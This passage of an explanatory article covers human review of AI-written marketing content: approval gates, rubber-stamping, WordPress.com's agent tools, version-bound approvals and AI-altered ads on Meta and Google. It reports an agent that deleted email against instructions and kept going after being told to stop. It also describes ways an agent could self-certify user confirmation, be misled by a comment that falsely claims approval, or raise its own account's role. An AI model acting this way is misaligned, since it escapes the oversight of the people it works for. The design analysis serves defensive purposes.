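# Human review of AI-generated marketing and publishing content: draft-and-confirm workflows, rules against automatic publication, and how to tell real oversight from nominal oversight

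## What human review of AI-written content means

Human review of AI-written content means that a person reads, corrects and approves text from an AI system, such as a blog post, news article, advertisement or product page, before an organisation publishes it. This step matters more now that the tools that write such text can also publish it. An AI agent, which is a system that can take actions through other software as well as write, can log in to a company's website and publish a post before anyone has read it. Many organisations therefore require a person's approval first. How much that achieves depends on the stage at which the person reviews the text, and on what they can see and do at that point.

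### One blog post, from brief to correction

A hypothetical company that sells water filters wants a blog post on how often to change the cartridge. An employee writes a brief that sets out the subject, the readers and the claims the post may make. Someone collects the sources, here the product manual and some test results, or lets the AI model find its own. The model writes a draft, an editor works on it, a manager approves it and the website's software publishes it. A week later, a customer points out that the post gives the cartridge's life as six months but the manual gives it as three, and someone corrects the page.

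A person can intervene at any of these points, but with different powers at each. Whoever writes the brief can prevent whole classes of problems, for example by forbidding health claims. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call this kind of influence anticipatory: a person sets the bounds before the system runs and revises them after seeing what it does. But the brief's author cannot catch the six-month error, because it does not exist yet. Whoever picks the sources decides what anyone can later check the draft against. During drafting, a person can do little except stop the model or prompt it again. The editor is the first person who could notice the wrong number, but will probably notice it only with the manual open. The manager can still reject the page, but a manager who sees only the finished, fluent text without the manual is less able to notice the error than the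 editor was.

Text can also change between approval and publication. If a colleague in marketing rewrites the headline after the manager has signed off, the manager has not approved the new version. Version binding prevents this problem by tying each approval to the exact text, so any later change cancels the approval. Once the post is live, a person can correct the page for future readers but can do little else.

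In a small company, one person may do all of this. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes how agents that ask for approval as they work blur the line between user and overseer. An employee who wants a post out by Friday is then also responsible for deciding whether to hold it back.

### Gates and switches

People use "human in the loop" loosely. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* applies it to anyone who gives feedback, validates output, makes decisions or labels data. By that standard, whoever wrote the brief is in the loop even if nobody reads the post before it goes out. A narrower sense is more useful for publishing, in which a person must act before an AI system's output takes effect. Baum and Laux test for this by asking whether the process could still produce its result without the person. If it couldn't, the person is a gate. If it could, but the person can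 change or block the result, the person is a switch, which is usually called human on the loop.

A workflow that requires the manager's approval can look almost the same on screen as one that only allows a veto. Suppose the filter post is scheduled for nine o'clock on Tuesday. In the first workflow, it stays in the queue until the manager clicks "approve". In the second, it goes live at nine unless the manager objects, so it goes out unread if the manager is off sick. A well-known scale of automation levels places these arrangements next to each other, but Baum and Laux argue that they differ in kind because the human's causal role is different.

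In a draft-and-confirm workflow, the AI may only prepare or propose content, and a person publishes it by explicitly confirming it. Auto-publishing is the release of AI-generated content to the public with no human action on that item. An approval gate is a point in a workflow that content cannot pass without a recorded approval. A no-auto-publish rule is any company policy, contract term, law or software restriction that forbids auto-publishing.

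Human review can be required by a written policy, which works only if people follow it. Salesforce's *Use Human in the Loop Practices in Your Business*, a training page, offers sample wording that requires customer-facing product documentation from automated systems to go through human review for brand voice, accuracy, ethical standards and legal compliance "before publication".

Software can enforce a review step. In WordPress, a publishing system for websites, a user with the role of Contributor can write posts but cannot publish them. A user posting as rexxertt once reported the opposite as a bug in *In Gutenberg, Contributor role can Publish articles*. Another user tried to reproduce it and found that the "Publish" button changed to "Submit for Review" on the first click, after which the post went to a status called Pending. The public can't see pending posts, according to PublishPress's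 WordPress documentation. Users in higher roles, such as Author, can publish their own posts without anyone else's review, so the restriction stops an AI tool logged in as a Contributor but not the same tool logged in as an Author. *Post Approval Process*, from the web firm Digital Deployment, describes how its editors review posts. The editor gets an email with the post's author, title and two links, which is enough to find the post but not much help in judging it. The editor then publishes the post or adds comments.

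Sometimes the user of the tool decides whether to use draft-and-confirm. In August 2025 Anthropic began piloting its Claude model as an agent in the Chrome browser, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that it prompted the user before high-risk actions such as publishing, purchasing or sharing personal data. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* now describes three modes, which the user selects from a drop-down menu. Claude can pause for approval before each action, run its own safety check on each action and ask only when needed (the default in the newer side panel), or skip approvals and checks altogether. A few actions, such as changing permission settings and entering sensitive information, need explicit permission in every mode, but publishing is not on that list or on the list of prohibited actions. Anthropic does advise users to stay close, or to return to manual approval, for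 messages sent in their name.

### Every item, a sample, or afterwards

An organisation that publishes a lot may not want a person to review every item before publication. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's media and technology regulator, acknowledges that continuous human oversight of all agent workflows becomes impractical at scale.

Sampling takes less of a reviewer's time than checking every draft. *The need for AI safeguards with human in the loop systems* (2025), from the software company SAS, describes a "random" stop, which pauses only randomly chosen runs so that a person can check their quality, and distinguishes it from approval in the traditional sense. If the filter company's editor reads one post in twenty, the editor learns roughly how often drafts go wrong, but the other nineteen still go out unread.

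Monitoring after publication means reading live pages, complaints or logs. Baum and Laux observe that such periodic review changes what the system does next but not the decision already made. Delaying a check doesn't by itself make it this kind of monitoring. An editor who reads the whole week's posts on Friday, before any go live, can still stop every one.

Their larger argument weighs against requiring approval of each item. They reserve the term "oversight" for the work of someone outside the process who is ready and able to intervene, and such a person may protect the public better than one who approves everything without judgement. That seems right for much automated work. It is harder to accept for publishing if the monitor sees the content only after release, because the monitor must then rely on being able to undo the release.

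### Why publication is the critical step

IMDA lists "sending communications" among the irreversible actions for which organisations should consider requiring human approval, along with permanently deleting data and making payments. Publishing a blog post can also be irreversible, because although the company can delete the post in seconds, this removes only its own copy.

Email is the clearest example. Jetpack, an add-on for WordPress sites, emails new posts to a site's subscribers by default, but it does not email them when a published post is updated. Subscribers to the filter company's blog would therefore still have the six-month figure in their inboxes and would not be sent the correction.

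Deleted material can also still appear in search results, according to Google's *Refresh outdated content* help page. A site's owner can ask Google to recrawl or hide a page. Anyone else can use the *Refresh Outdated Content* tool. Each request can take a few days to process and covers only one address, so a post that appears under several addresses needs several requests.

AI search services, which answer questions with a written summary and links, can also keep citing material after it is deleted. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, posted 27 articles on nine publishing platforms, deleted them all after the eleventh day and continued querying ten such services. Citations fell, but Doubao, a Chinese service, still cited the deleted posts about an invented concept on days 12 to 15, the last days of the experiment. Citations on another of the three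 topics had stopped by day 12. The result does not directly apply to a company blog, because the articles were on platforms that the services already tended to cite. In a separate test, they put as many as 40 posts on a self-hosted WordPress site and saw no citations within a week.

TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories exposed via Microsoft Copilot* reports that the security company Lasso found more than 20,000 code repositories that Microsoft's AI assistant could still reach after their owners had made them private. A reader who takes a screenshot also has a copy that nobody can withdraw.

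The reason to require review before publication is that it can prevent harm that a later review can only partly repair. This applies even to a post about water filters, where most mistakes do little harm however many copies survive.

### Two hundred approvals a day

An approval step can be in the right place in a workflow and still provide no real oversight. For example, an editor might receive 200 AI drafts in an eight-hour shift, which leaves under two and a half minutes for each. Every draft comes with a short summary, no sources and a green "approve" button, while rejecting one means filling out a form with reasons. The editor reads the first few drafts each morning, then only the headlines, and then approves the rest without reading them. The log still records 200 approvals by a named person.

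This is nominal review, an approval step that exists on paper or on screen but has little chance of changing what the organisation publishes. In real review, someone with the knowledge, time, sources and authority to change or stop the content examines its substance. The reviewer also has to leave good drafts alone, since an editor who changes a correct three months to six makes the post worse. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) includes the risks that human intervention introduces among those that oversight should reduce.

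The University of Kent's *Is a Human in the Loop Enough?* describes a similar situation in casework. A staff member with dozens of cases waiting sees a summary and can approve, edit or refer, and approving is quickest. The system has already selected what looks relevant and presented one action as the default. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a study of tutors who review students' chats with an AI, says that a gate people pass as a matter of routine "supplies no oversight at all". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes in-the-loop control as the strongest and slowest kind, and says it "degrades into rubber-stamping under throughput". Rubber-stamped approvals still look good from outside. *Humanwashing* (2026) objects that AI developers offer a human in the loop as assurance while too few people examine what human oversight means.

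One problem for the editor is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that this bias becomes more likely when a system works reliably, because people then have good reason to turn their attention elsewhere.

### Five questions for any approval step

Anyone trying to tell real review from nominal review can start with these:

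1. Must a person act before publication?
2. Can that person change or stop the text?
3. Does that person have the knowledge and the sources?
4. Is there enough time?
5. Does anyone check that the review happens?

Sterz and colleagues argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if four conditions hold. The person needs causal power, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. They need epistemic access, which is sufficient knowledge of the situation and of what they could do about it. They need self-control, the ability to decide on a course of action and follow it through, which someone too tired or bored to pay attention lacks. And they need fitting intentions, meaning that they want to do the job properly. All four come in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting, so a post about drug doses needs more than a post about filter cartridges.

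None of the four conditions requires a person to act before publication, so a monitor who steps in only when something goes wrong could meet them all. The need for review before publication comes from publishing itself, because much remains after content is deleted.

A reviewer has causal power if they can change or stop the text. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", controls that only seem to make a difference, like a stop button that does not work. A "reject" button is a pseudo-option if the post is published even after the reviewer rejects it.

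Knowledge and sources give reviewers epistemic access. Baum and Laux distinguish a person who could reach the same judgement independently from one whose judgement depends on what the system shows them. An editor who knows about cartridges only from the draft can correct its punctuation but can't independently check what it says about cartridges. IMDA describes a stricter arrangement at the accounting and consulting firm PwC Singapore, where an AI system drafts sections of internal reports. The firm treats the output as a first draft, and users or subject specialists check its accuracy, completeness and fit with established methods before anyone relies on it. IMDA's account gives no figures on what the specialists catch.

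Sterz and colleagues list time pressure as a threat to two conditions: epistemic access and, in extreme cases, causal power. A long day under time pressure also exhausts reviewers, which weakens a third condition, self-control.

Intentions are the hardest thing to judge from outside. The editor with 200 drafts may have started out conscientious, and a manager with a weekly target for posts has a reason to approve drafts without careful review. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that designers may be unable to exclude people with conflicting interests, but that motivating, satisfying work makes good intentions more likely.

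An organisation can observe any of this only indirectly, by checking that the review happens. IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or modify an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. A low rate or a short time may be a sign of rubber-stamping, but it may also mean that the drafts are good. Checks on reviewers can also backfire. Sterz and colleagues point out that people who must file a report after every override may stop overriding. The invented editor has the same incentive, because she can approve a draft with one click but must write a paragraph to reject it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes asking reviewers to document their reasons for agreeing as well as for disagreeing, which would at least make approval and rejection take the same effort.

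## WordPress.com: agents that draft and people who confirm

WordPress.com, Automattic's hosting service for sites built with the WordPress software, uses a draft-and-confirm workflow. Its public documentation is detailed enough to show which safeguards are enforced on an AI agent and which depend on the agent's cooperation. Automattic began letting outside agents read customers' sites in October 2025 and write to them on 20 March 2026. PPC Land (2026) credits the announcement of write access to the developer advocate Jonathan Bossenger. The Next Web's *WordPress.com lets AI agents write, publish, and manage your site* (2026) described the arrangement as having "human approval at every step", but this depends on the agent asking for approval.

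### What an agent can do

Agents connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets an AI app such as Claude or ChatGPT find and use the tools on another company's server. Automattic counted 19 new operations across six types of content: posts, pages, comments, media, categories and tags. The *WordPress.com MCP tools reference* describes 17 of them. An agent can create, update and delete every type of content except media. For media, it can only delete files or edit their details, such as captions.

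All of this is opt-in. According to *MCP on WordPress.com*, turning on access enables the tools for reading a site but leaves the tools for writing to it switched off. The owner then chooses which ones to enable. Automattic added several other protections, which depend on different things:

| Protection | When it acts | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| A switch for each operation | Before the agent can use it | WordPress.com's server |
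| The user's role on the site | At each request | WordPress.com's server |
| Draft as the default status | When the agent creates a post or page | The server, unless the agent sends another status |
| A stated plan and a request for confirmation | Before each change | The agent |
| A warning that a change will go live at once | Before an edit to a published post | The agent |
| A trash folder that keeps items for 30 days | After a deletion | WordPress.com's server |
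| An activity log | After a change | Someone reading it |

The trash protects the owner from losing deleted work, but it doesn't cover edits. The tools reference classifies updates as only partly reversible because the previous values are lost. The trash also covers less than it used to. The March 2026 version of the support page *Enable MCP tool access for AI agents* listed deleted media as recoverable for 30 days. By 20 May, the page listed deletions of media, categories and tags as permanent.

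### One post, from request to live page

Suppose the owner of the water-filter company wants to use Claude for the post about changing cartridges. The process would go roughly like this:

1. The owner turns on MCP access in the account settings, then enables the tools for creating and updating posts.
2. The owner adds WordPress.com to Claude. A browser window opens, and the owner logs in and authorises the connection. Claude receives an access token that expires, never the password, and from then on it acts with the rights of the owner's account.
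3. The owner asks for a post on how often to change the cartridge. Claude asks the server which operations exist and which fields a new post needs, and writes the text.
4. Claude says that it plans to create a draft with a certain title and asks for confirmation. The owner says yes.
5. Claude sends the post to the server with a field called `user_confirmed` set to true. It leaves out the status, so the server saves a draft and returns a link.
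6. The owner opens the draft and reads it with the manual at hand, or doesn't.
7. The owner tells Claude to publish the post. Claude states this plan, the owner says yes again, and Claude sends an update that changes the status to "publish". The post is live immediately.

The last request is an ordinary one. The March support page includes a prompt to change a draft's status to published among its examples.

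By the end, the owner has confirmed two actions based on descriptions of what Claude was about to do, without necessarily reading the post. These confirmations are a good way to catch a misunderstanding, such as Claude choosing the wrong post or publishing something the owner wanted to keep as a draft. They are poorly suited to catching a wrong figure for the cartridge's life, because "publish the cartridge post" describes the action accurately whether or not the figure is right.

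The draft stage is also optional. An agent creating a post can set its status to "publish", or to "future" with a date to schedule it. If the owner's first message was "write a post about cartridges and put it on the blog", a single yes could be enough to publish it. *WordPress MCP tools*, the documentation for WordPress VIP, Automattic's service for large organisations, says a new post is a draft "unless publish is explicit".

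### Who fills in the confirmation

The tools reference calls the confirmation flow mandatory and says that write operations "are never auto-executed". The mechanism it describes supports a weaker claim, that the agent must describe its plan, ask the user and then include the user's confirmation in its request to the server. Scalekit's *WordPress MCP*, a copy of the tool definitions from September 2026, likewise tells the agent to describe the change, ask and wait for an answer, then call the tool again with `user_confirmed: true`.

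The server requires the field stating that the user agreed, but the agent fills it in. Neither document describes a way for the server to check whether the agent asked the user or what the user answered. An agent that skipped the question could send the same request as one that asked it. In the documented design, only an instruction to the agent requires it to get the user's agreement.

The field probably still helps, because a model has to state something false to skip the question, and well-trained models may be less likely to do that than to overlook an instruction. For some operations, such as changing a collaborator's role, an agent that omits the field gets back a preview to show the site's owner before trying again. The preview describes the change accurately, but the owner sees it only if the agent passes it on. For changes to a site's settings, the definitions tell the agent to describe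 the change and wait for approval, but they don't mention the field.

The AI app may provide a separate check. According to the support page, the agent finds the right tool and asks for permission to use it. If the app's own code displays that question and waits for a click, the model can't skip it. But the strength of this check varies from app to app, and it disappears if the app offers "always allow" and the user chooses it. The March design made that choice especially risky because every write operation went through a single tool. A user who permanently allowed the tool to save drafts would also have allowed publishing and deletion. Anthropic's *WordPress*, the connector's listing in December 2026, shows separate tools for creating, updating and deleting content items, but none specifically for publishing them.

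### When an agent loses the instruction

According to Nicastro's *WordPress.com Enables AI Agents to Write & Manage Content*, Automattic named OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers, as one that can use the new tools. A month before the launch, Summer Yue, an AI alignment researcher at Meta, described on social media how an OpenClaw agent had deleted email without permission. Yue had asked it to go through an inbox, suggest what to archive or delete, and do nothing until told to.

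By Yue's account, this had worked on a small test inbox. The real inbox was much larger, so the agent ran short of space for the conversation and replaced the earlier part with a summary, a process called compaction. The summary left out the instruction to wait. The agent started deleting messages and kept going when Yue used a phone to tell it to stop, so Yue had to run to the computer to stop it.

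The explanation is Yue's own, but the basic problem is clear without it. The agent had permission to delete email, and the only restriction was an instruction in a conversation. Read-only access would have prevented the deletions even if the agent had lost that instruction.

WordPress.com's design is less exposed to this failure. Its instruction to ask for confirmation is in the tool definitions, which an AI app normally sends to the model with each request, so compacting the conversation shouldn't remove it. But the model could still misread the conversation. If the owner says "looks good" about a headline, an agent might take that as permission to publish the whole post. Agents that manage comments also read text written by strangers, and a comment could falsely claim that the owner has already approved everything. An agent that accepted this claim would mistakenly fill in `user_confirmed: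 true`.

OpenAI's January 2025 system card for Operator, an early agent that used a web browser, reported a test of 607 tasks across 20 categories of risky actions. On average, Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that called for it. The model is long out of date and the test was not specifically about publishing, so the figure doesn't show how current agents would behave on a blog. But even at that rate, an agent that handled five posts a week would publish about 21 of the year's 260 posts without asking.

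More frequent questions are not an easy fix, since people who see too many of them may stop reading them.

### What a role can prevent

The server can check a user's role without relying on the agent, which it can't do with the confirmation field. Whatever the agent puts in that field, it should be unable to publish from a Contributor's account, even if it forgot an instruction, misread one or followed a malicious comment.

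But this protection depends on the account, because an agent has the same rights as the person who connected it. On a one-person site that person is an administrator, so the agent can do almost anything. To restrict the agent, the owner of the filter company would have to create a second account with the Contributor role, connect the agent to that account, and publish from the first.

By September, the tool definitions that Scalekit copied included operations for inviting people to a site and changing their roles, including to administrator. Another agent with administrator rights could therefore change the drafting agent's account from Contributor to Author, which would let it publish its own posts. The definitions instruct the agent to get the owner's explicit confirmation before changing a role, but this again depends on the agent following the instruction.

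Software bugs can also bypass permissions. *Agent Abilities for MCP* is a plugin, or add-on, that gives agents access to WordPress sites through a set of controlled operations, all off by default. Version 1.4.2 fixed a bug that could publish a post even if the agent had correctly followed the user's instruction to create a draft. It also fixed a related gap in the permissions for scheduled posts. WordPress checks permissions in the code that handles a request, so a plugin that reaches the database another way has to make the same checks itself. Before relying on a draft-only account, an organisation should log in as the agent and try to publish something.

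### Three stricter designs

The simplest stricter design is a draft-only credential. *Agent Abilities for MCP* supports this with a setting that forces everything an agent creates to remain a draft, and with a dedicated low-privilege user for the agent. *Axtolab AI Connector*, another plugin, allows an action only if both the connection's permissions and the user's role permit it.

Axtolab also requires agents to send a code, called a confirmation token, with any request to publish, trash or restore content. This prevents an agent from publishing alone only if the server sends the code to a person, who then passes it on. If the server sends the code straight to the agent, the agent just has to make two requests instead of one.

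A draft-only credential guarantees that someone else publishes the post, but it doesn't help that person judge the post. This is especially a problem for edits to existing pages, where the change may be one number in a thousand words.

A proposal queue handles edits better. In *DraftFence AI Review*, a WordPress plugin, an agent can change existing content only by submitting a proposal for an administrator to approve. The administrator sees the old and new versions together, with a badge on larger or more sensitive changes. In the cartridge post, the administrator could see a change from three months to six without rereading the page, but would still need the manual to know which number is right. The plugin also limits an agent's hourly operations, which could keep the queue from growing faster than anyone can read it. Administrators can undo an approved change with one click or shut off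 the agent's access with an emergency switch.

DraftFence requires a different account to approve what the agent proposes, which its developers say prevents an AI from approving its own changes. But the plugin offers approval both as a button on a screen and as an operation that other software can call. A company that gave a second agent a reviewer's account could therefore meet the requirement with no person involved. The software can check that two accounts took part, but the organisation has to make sure that a person controls one of them.

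Organisations can also require several people to approve the same item. A paid add-on for one WordPress plugin lets a site's owner name the people or roles that must sign off on an agent's request, and choose whether one approval is enough or all of them must agree. Without the add-on, one administrator's approval is enough. Letting any one of five people approve a post makes it easier to publish, since the least careful of them can approve it alone.

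A sequence of approvals works best if each person checks something different. At the filter company, a technician could check the figures against the manual, and then a manager could decide whether the company wants to make those claims. If both just read the post and click "approve", each may assume that the other has checked the numbers. Sequences are also slow, and the longer a post waits between approvals, the more chances someone has to change it.

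### Promises not to publish

Some products have a built-in rule against automatic publication. DraftFence's developers say the plugin doesn't publish AI-generated content, but saves new content as drafts and holds changes to existing content for approval. The plugin's page in the WordPress directory had no user reviews to support or contradict this claim. The rule also applies only to what passes through DraftFence. The developers suggest running the plugin alongside other AI connections, and an agent can publish directly through any connection that has an Author's rights.

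A vendor can also change how it describes confirmation. In June 2026, *WordPress.com Connector Risk*, a page by the security company PromptArmor about the connection between WordPress.com and Claude, reproduced a description that included the sentence "Every change is confirmed by you." By 4 December, the description in Anthropic's directory told users to choose whether the agent "asks before every change or goes ahead on its own".

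The new description doesn't specify which setting controls this or what the default is. Owners can apparently still confirm every change, but the product no longer requires everyone to do so. A company that relied on the earlier sentence as its rule against automatic publication would now have to check its settings.

By then, owners could also instruct WordPress.com's own agent by email or from the messaging app Telegram, according to *Use AI tools on WordPress.com*, a support page from May. For email, the page says the agent receives the message, acts on the site and replies, but it mentions no confirmation in between.

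A permanent promise from a vendor would be useful, but the customer can't enforce it through the product alone. The customer can at least control the role of the agent's account.

### Binding an approval to a version

The designs above mostly control who can publish, but a gate also has to control what they publish. WordPress's standard statuses (draft, pending, scheduled, published and private) don't do this, because none of them means "approved" or records which text a reviewer read.

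A minimal approval system needs six states, and rules for moving between them:

| From | What happens | To |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | The agent or an employee submits a version | In review |
| In review | The reviewer approves that version | Approved |
| In review | The reviewer turns it down | Rejected |
| In review or approved | Anyone changes the content | Draft |
| In review or approved | The deadline passes | Expired |
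| Approved | The server confirms that the content matches the approval and the deadline has not passed | Published |
| Rejected or expired | Someone reopens the post | Draft |

The agent's account can edit and submit drafts but can't approve them. When someone edits a published post, the system creates a new draft and keeps the old version online until the draft has gone through the same steps.

Version binding makes "that version" precise. When someone submits a post, the system computes a hash, a short code derived from the content. The same content always gives the same code, and changing "three" to "six" gives a different one. The approval record stores the code along with the reviewer's name, the time and a deadline. Just before publication, the server computes the code again from the content about to go live. It publishes the post only if this code matches the approved one and the deadline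 has not passed.

"Content" has to include more than the body of a WordPress.com post, which also has a title, an excerpt, a featured image, a description for search engines, and options for newsletters and social media. An approval that covered only the body would let an agent rewrite the sentence that people see in search results. Captions are a less obvious problem because, according to the tools reference, a change to an image's caption or alternative text takes effect immediately wherever the site uses the image. An agent could therefore put a wrong claim on a published page without editing the page.

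The system should also compute the code from the post saved on the server, because WordPress sometimes strips formatting it doesn't allow, and the saved post may differ from the text the reviewer saw in a chat window.

DraftFence has a form of version binding that blocks an approval if the content has changed since the agent made the proposal. The developers added this check in version 0.3.0; earlier versions had an approval queue without it. The check covers proposed changes to existing content, while a new post is an ordinary draft that someone publishes through WordPress.

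Without version binding, a gate can fail even when everyone follows the procedure.

**A late edit.** On Monday, an editor at the filter company checks the cartridge post against the manual and marks it as approved in a spreadsheet. On Tuesday, a colleague asks the agent to make the introduction livelier. The agent describes its plan, the colleague says yes, and the new introduction gives the cartridge's life as "up to six months". On Wednesday, someone sees the approval in the spreadsheet and publishes the post. The agent asked for confirmation, but from the person in the conversation, who had no reason to think about the number. With version binding, Tuesday's edit would have cancelled Monday's approval and returned the post to draft. (Changes that an AI makes after sign-off can also matter legally, under EU rules on AI-written text.)

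In a bulk approval, an editor might read 40 waiting posts and then click "approve all". Meanwhile, the agent has submitted another post and revised one that the editor had already read. If "all" means whatever is in the queue at the moment of the click, the editor has approved 41 posts, two of which they have never seen in their current form. The March support page suggests a request with the same weakness, asking an agent to approve the pending comments on a blog, which would include any that arrived after the owner last looked. Version binding fixes this by sending the codes of the 40 versions that the editor opened. The server approves the 39 that still match and leaves the revised post and the new one in the queue. It would do the same if the editor had opened all 40 posts without reading them, so version binding can't make a nominal review real.

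A scheduled post can change after an editor approves it. Suppose the editor approves a post on Friday and schedules it for nine o'clock on Tuesday. On Sunday, the agent rewords it after a request to refresh the wording across the site. At nine on Tuesday, WordPress publishes the new wording. WordPress.com's warning about changes that go live at once may not help, because its documentation ties the warning to posts that are already published. The server has to compare the codes on Tuesday, because on Friday, when the editor schedules the post, they will still match.

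Even then, a matching code shows only that the post hasn't changed since it was approved. If the manufacturer issues a new manual on Monday that cuts the cartridge's life to two months, the approved post is now wrong, but its code still matches. Approvals therefore have a deadline, after which they are marked "expired". If the company's approvals last 48 hours, Friday's approval runs out on Sunday, and the editor has to review the post again before it can go out on Tuesday. A shorter deadline means more repeated work, so it makes sense to set it by how quickly the facts can change, perhaps a day for prices and much longer for a post on how to unscrew a filter housing.

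## Meta and Google: AI-made advertisements and the advertiser's approval

Meta and Google, the two largest advertising platforms, can turn one advertisement into hundreds of versions and choose which one each person sees, whereas an agent on WordPress.com usually produces one post that the site's owner can read before publishing. The advertiser supplies text, images and a budget, and the platform's AI may rewrite the text or redraw the images. Some changes require the advertiser's agreement first, but others happen unless the advertiser objects, and these can affect ads that are already running.

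### What Meta changes and what it shows first

Advantage+ is Meta's name for the automated features in Ads Manager, the software companies use to buy ads on Facebook and Instagram. *Explaining Advantage+* (Rijo, 2026) distinguishes plain "Advantage" features, which widen a setting a person has chosen, from "Advantage+" features, which replace that choice.

Meta's features that alter the ads themselves are called Advantage+ creative. *Get Started with Advantage+ Creative*, Meta's guide for companies whose own software places ads, lists 20 of them, not counting music. Some only crop an image or adjust its brightness. Others generate new material, such as a different background for a product or a Spanish voiceover that sounds like the original English speaker.

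If an ad uses features that generate material with AI, the company's software must create it with the status "paused". The advertiser looks at previews and then sets the ad to "active". An advertiser who dislikes a preview must recreate the ad without the feature that produced it. This is a draft-and-confirm workflow, but software can also set the ad to "active", and the guide describes no check that anyone opened a preview.

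The previews are also incomplete. Meta names nine of the 20 features as supporting previews, and the nine don't include AI-generated stickers or translated text. For a translated voiceover, the preview covers only the first six seconds. Meta generates the full version after publication, and the advertiser can't edit it. If the video is 30 seconds long, nobody at the advertiser has heard the last 24 seconds of translated speech when the ad goes live. For generated backgrounds, the advertiser sees a stock picture if the real preview isn't ready, according to Meta's *Get Started with the Generative AI Features on Marketing API*. An older Meta guide, posted by PPC Land (2024), included a warning that audiences might see versions other than the examples on screen. An advertiser who opens every preview can therefore still miss some of the variants that run.

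Generated text is easier to inspect, because Meta returns it as a list before the ad runs. Meta's sample shows why someone should read the list. The sample starts with a line offering a "cool LED TV at cheap price", and the alternatives include the phrases "unbeatable price" and "high-quality options". "Unbeatable price" implies that nobody sells the televisions for less, which a shop may not be able to show even if it can show that they are cheap.

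It is harder to establish which features are on by default. In the developer guide, Meta describes only one feature as on by default, the one that fits images to different positions on the page. People who work in Ads Manager describe many more. Susan Harangi of the agency Edge Marketing told Gray (2026), in *Agencies disable Meta's AI creative tools*, that Meta applies a number of enhancements unless the agency opts out, including to ads launched before those features existed. An account-wide setting also lets Meta test new AI features. Jon Loomer's *New Test Features for AI Generation* puts the tests at fewer than 5% of an advertiser's impressions (the times an ad appears on someone's screen). An advertiser can untick the whole programme or remove particular features, but has to know that the programme exists.

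### What Google writes and where the advertiser finds it

Google's equivalent for text is "text customization", formerly "automatically created assets". It is on by default in Performance Max, a campaign type that runs across Google's services, according to Google's *About text customization in Performance Max campaigns*. It is also on by default when an advertiser enables AI Max, a package of AI settings for ads in search results, according to Google's *About text customization in Search campaigns*. Fernandez (2026), in *Google clarifies how AI writes Performance Max text customization copy*, reported that Google would automatically move campaigns already using the feature to AI Max from September 2026.

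The AI draws on the page the ad links to, the rest of the website and the company's current ads. Using these sources probably makes it less likely to invent claims, but a headline can still leave out a condition. If the water-filter company's page says that filters last "up to twelve months in under-sink systems", a headline promising twelve months would be wrong for its other products.

Advertisers can see the generated text in reports and remove individual lines, according to Google's *Text customization frequently asked questions*. Neither step requires the advertiser to approve the text before it runs, so a new headline can reach the public before anyone at the advertiser's company has read it. To remove a line in a Search campaign, the advertiser opens the ad's asset details, finds the line and confirms its permanent removal.

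Advertisers can turn text customization off entirely, but Google's *Turn text customization on or off in Search campaigns* warns that this also turns off final URL expansion, which lets Google send people to a different page of the site from the one the advertiser chose. An advertiser that wants final URL expansion therefore has to accept text customization too.

Google also lets advertisers review AI-generated assets before applying them. Advertisers can generate headlines, images and videos in its Asset Studio and bring them into a campaign. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads New Pre-Fill Asset Groups With Generated Assets* describes a prompt to review these assets and apply them with a single click. The prompt gives advertisers a real opportunity to check the assets, although one click applies the whole batch.

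### Odd images and switches that came back on

Snag, a British tights brand, says it never uses generative AI in its advertising, but its customers began complaining about artificial-looking ads. *Meta is auto-generating AI ads for its advertisers* (Parisi, 2026) reports that Brie Read, Snag's chief executive, provided screenshots, including one of a woman with three legs. Read said Meta's AI had also made models thinner and replaced Black models with white women, even though Snag had opted out of every AI feature it could find.

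Marketing Brew's *Meta’s AI push has made its way into ad creative* (2026) dates Snag's first sightings to the summer of 2025, while Parisi's article dates them to around January 2026. Parisi also reports that Meta told Read it had turned the feature off for all advertisers, whereas Marketing Brew reports that Meta turned off AI testing for Snag's account. The narrower version seems more likely, because a Meta spokesperson, Simone Levien, told Marketing Brew in April that "we run these tests with a small share of ad impressions". Levien added that advertisers could opt out at any time and were always in control, but declined to discuss the specific cases on the record.

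Other advertisers reported that opting out didn't last. In November 2025, PiunikaWeb (2025) described a banner in Ads Manager announcing that Meta had turned on an enhancement called "Reveal details over time" for active ads. It adds information from the advertiser's website or app-store page when someone looks at an ad for a few seconds. Dozens of advertisers on Reddit said Meta had turned it on for their ads although they had disabled AI testing for their accounts. Meghan Kelly of the agency Formada Social wrote that AI features came back on even when the agency duplicated ads that had already been approved.

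According to The Next Web's *Meta is pushing brands onto its AI ad tools*, several agencies told Business Insider that a bug was responsible. One said a Meta representative had offered to check its ads by hand before a big launch. Meta replied that its terms make advertisers responsible for reviewing AI outputs, which can contain mistakes.

None of this shows how common the problem is. Ashley Banks of Iced Media, an agency officially partnered with Meta, told Parisi that she hadn't seen other cases of AI ads running without an advertiser's consent, though she agreed that many features are on by default.

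The case of REI, an American outdoor retailer, is better documented because the company confirmed it. In June 2026 REI said that Meta had "auto-enrolled us in an AI personalization tool", which altered a supplier's photograph in an Instagram ad (PPC Land, 2026). The altered image showed a bicycle with two sets of handlebars, according to the OECD's *Meta AI Alters REI Bike Ad, Causing Consumer Backlash* (2026). It circulated for about a week. An employee could have carefully checked and approved the original photograph without having a chance to stop the altered one.

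Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta’s AI ads included unapproved discounts*, reported in November that Meta's tools had shown customers discount offers even where the advertiser had turned promotions off. Extra handlebars are easy to notice, but a wrong price in an otherwise normal ad may go unnoticed until a customer tries to claim it.

### Five hundred ads from 25 parts

Suppose the water-filter company sells a jug cartridge that lasts three months and an under-sink filter that lasts a year. It gives the platform 10 headlines, 5 descriptions and 10 images, four showing the jug and six showing the under-sink filter. The platform can combine one of each in 10 × 5 × 10 = 500 ways.

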